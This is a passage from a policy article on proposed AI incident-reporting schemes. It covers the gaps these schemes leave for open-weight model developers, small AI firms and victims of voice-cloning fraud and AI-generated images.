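Developers of open-weight models fit awkwardly into all of these plans. They can't see what people do with a model after downloading it, so they have few cases to report. They could still explain how users remove a model's safeguards, and they could learn which weaknesses to fix before the next release. Of the four drafts, only SAFE's explicitly treats open and proprietary systems alike. Hersman's centre would begin with the leading AI companies.

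Small AI firms are also likely to be missing from the loop. A start-up with ten employees can't spare one to wait for a security clearance, and it may not belong to an ISAC. Yet an offender banned by a large provider may well go to a small one with fewer checks. The task force's discussion covered critical industries, which leaves out many ordinary small businesses that suffer the same attacks.

Victims have the smallest role in all of the designs. SAFE's draft principles include prompt notice to affected organisations but don't mention affected individuals. The grandfather who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice can complain to the FBI, whose analysts may connect his case with others. The woman in the AI-made picture can ask each platform to remove it. But neither she nor the platforms have an obvious place to report the service that made it, so that app stores and payment companies could cut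 off that service.
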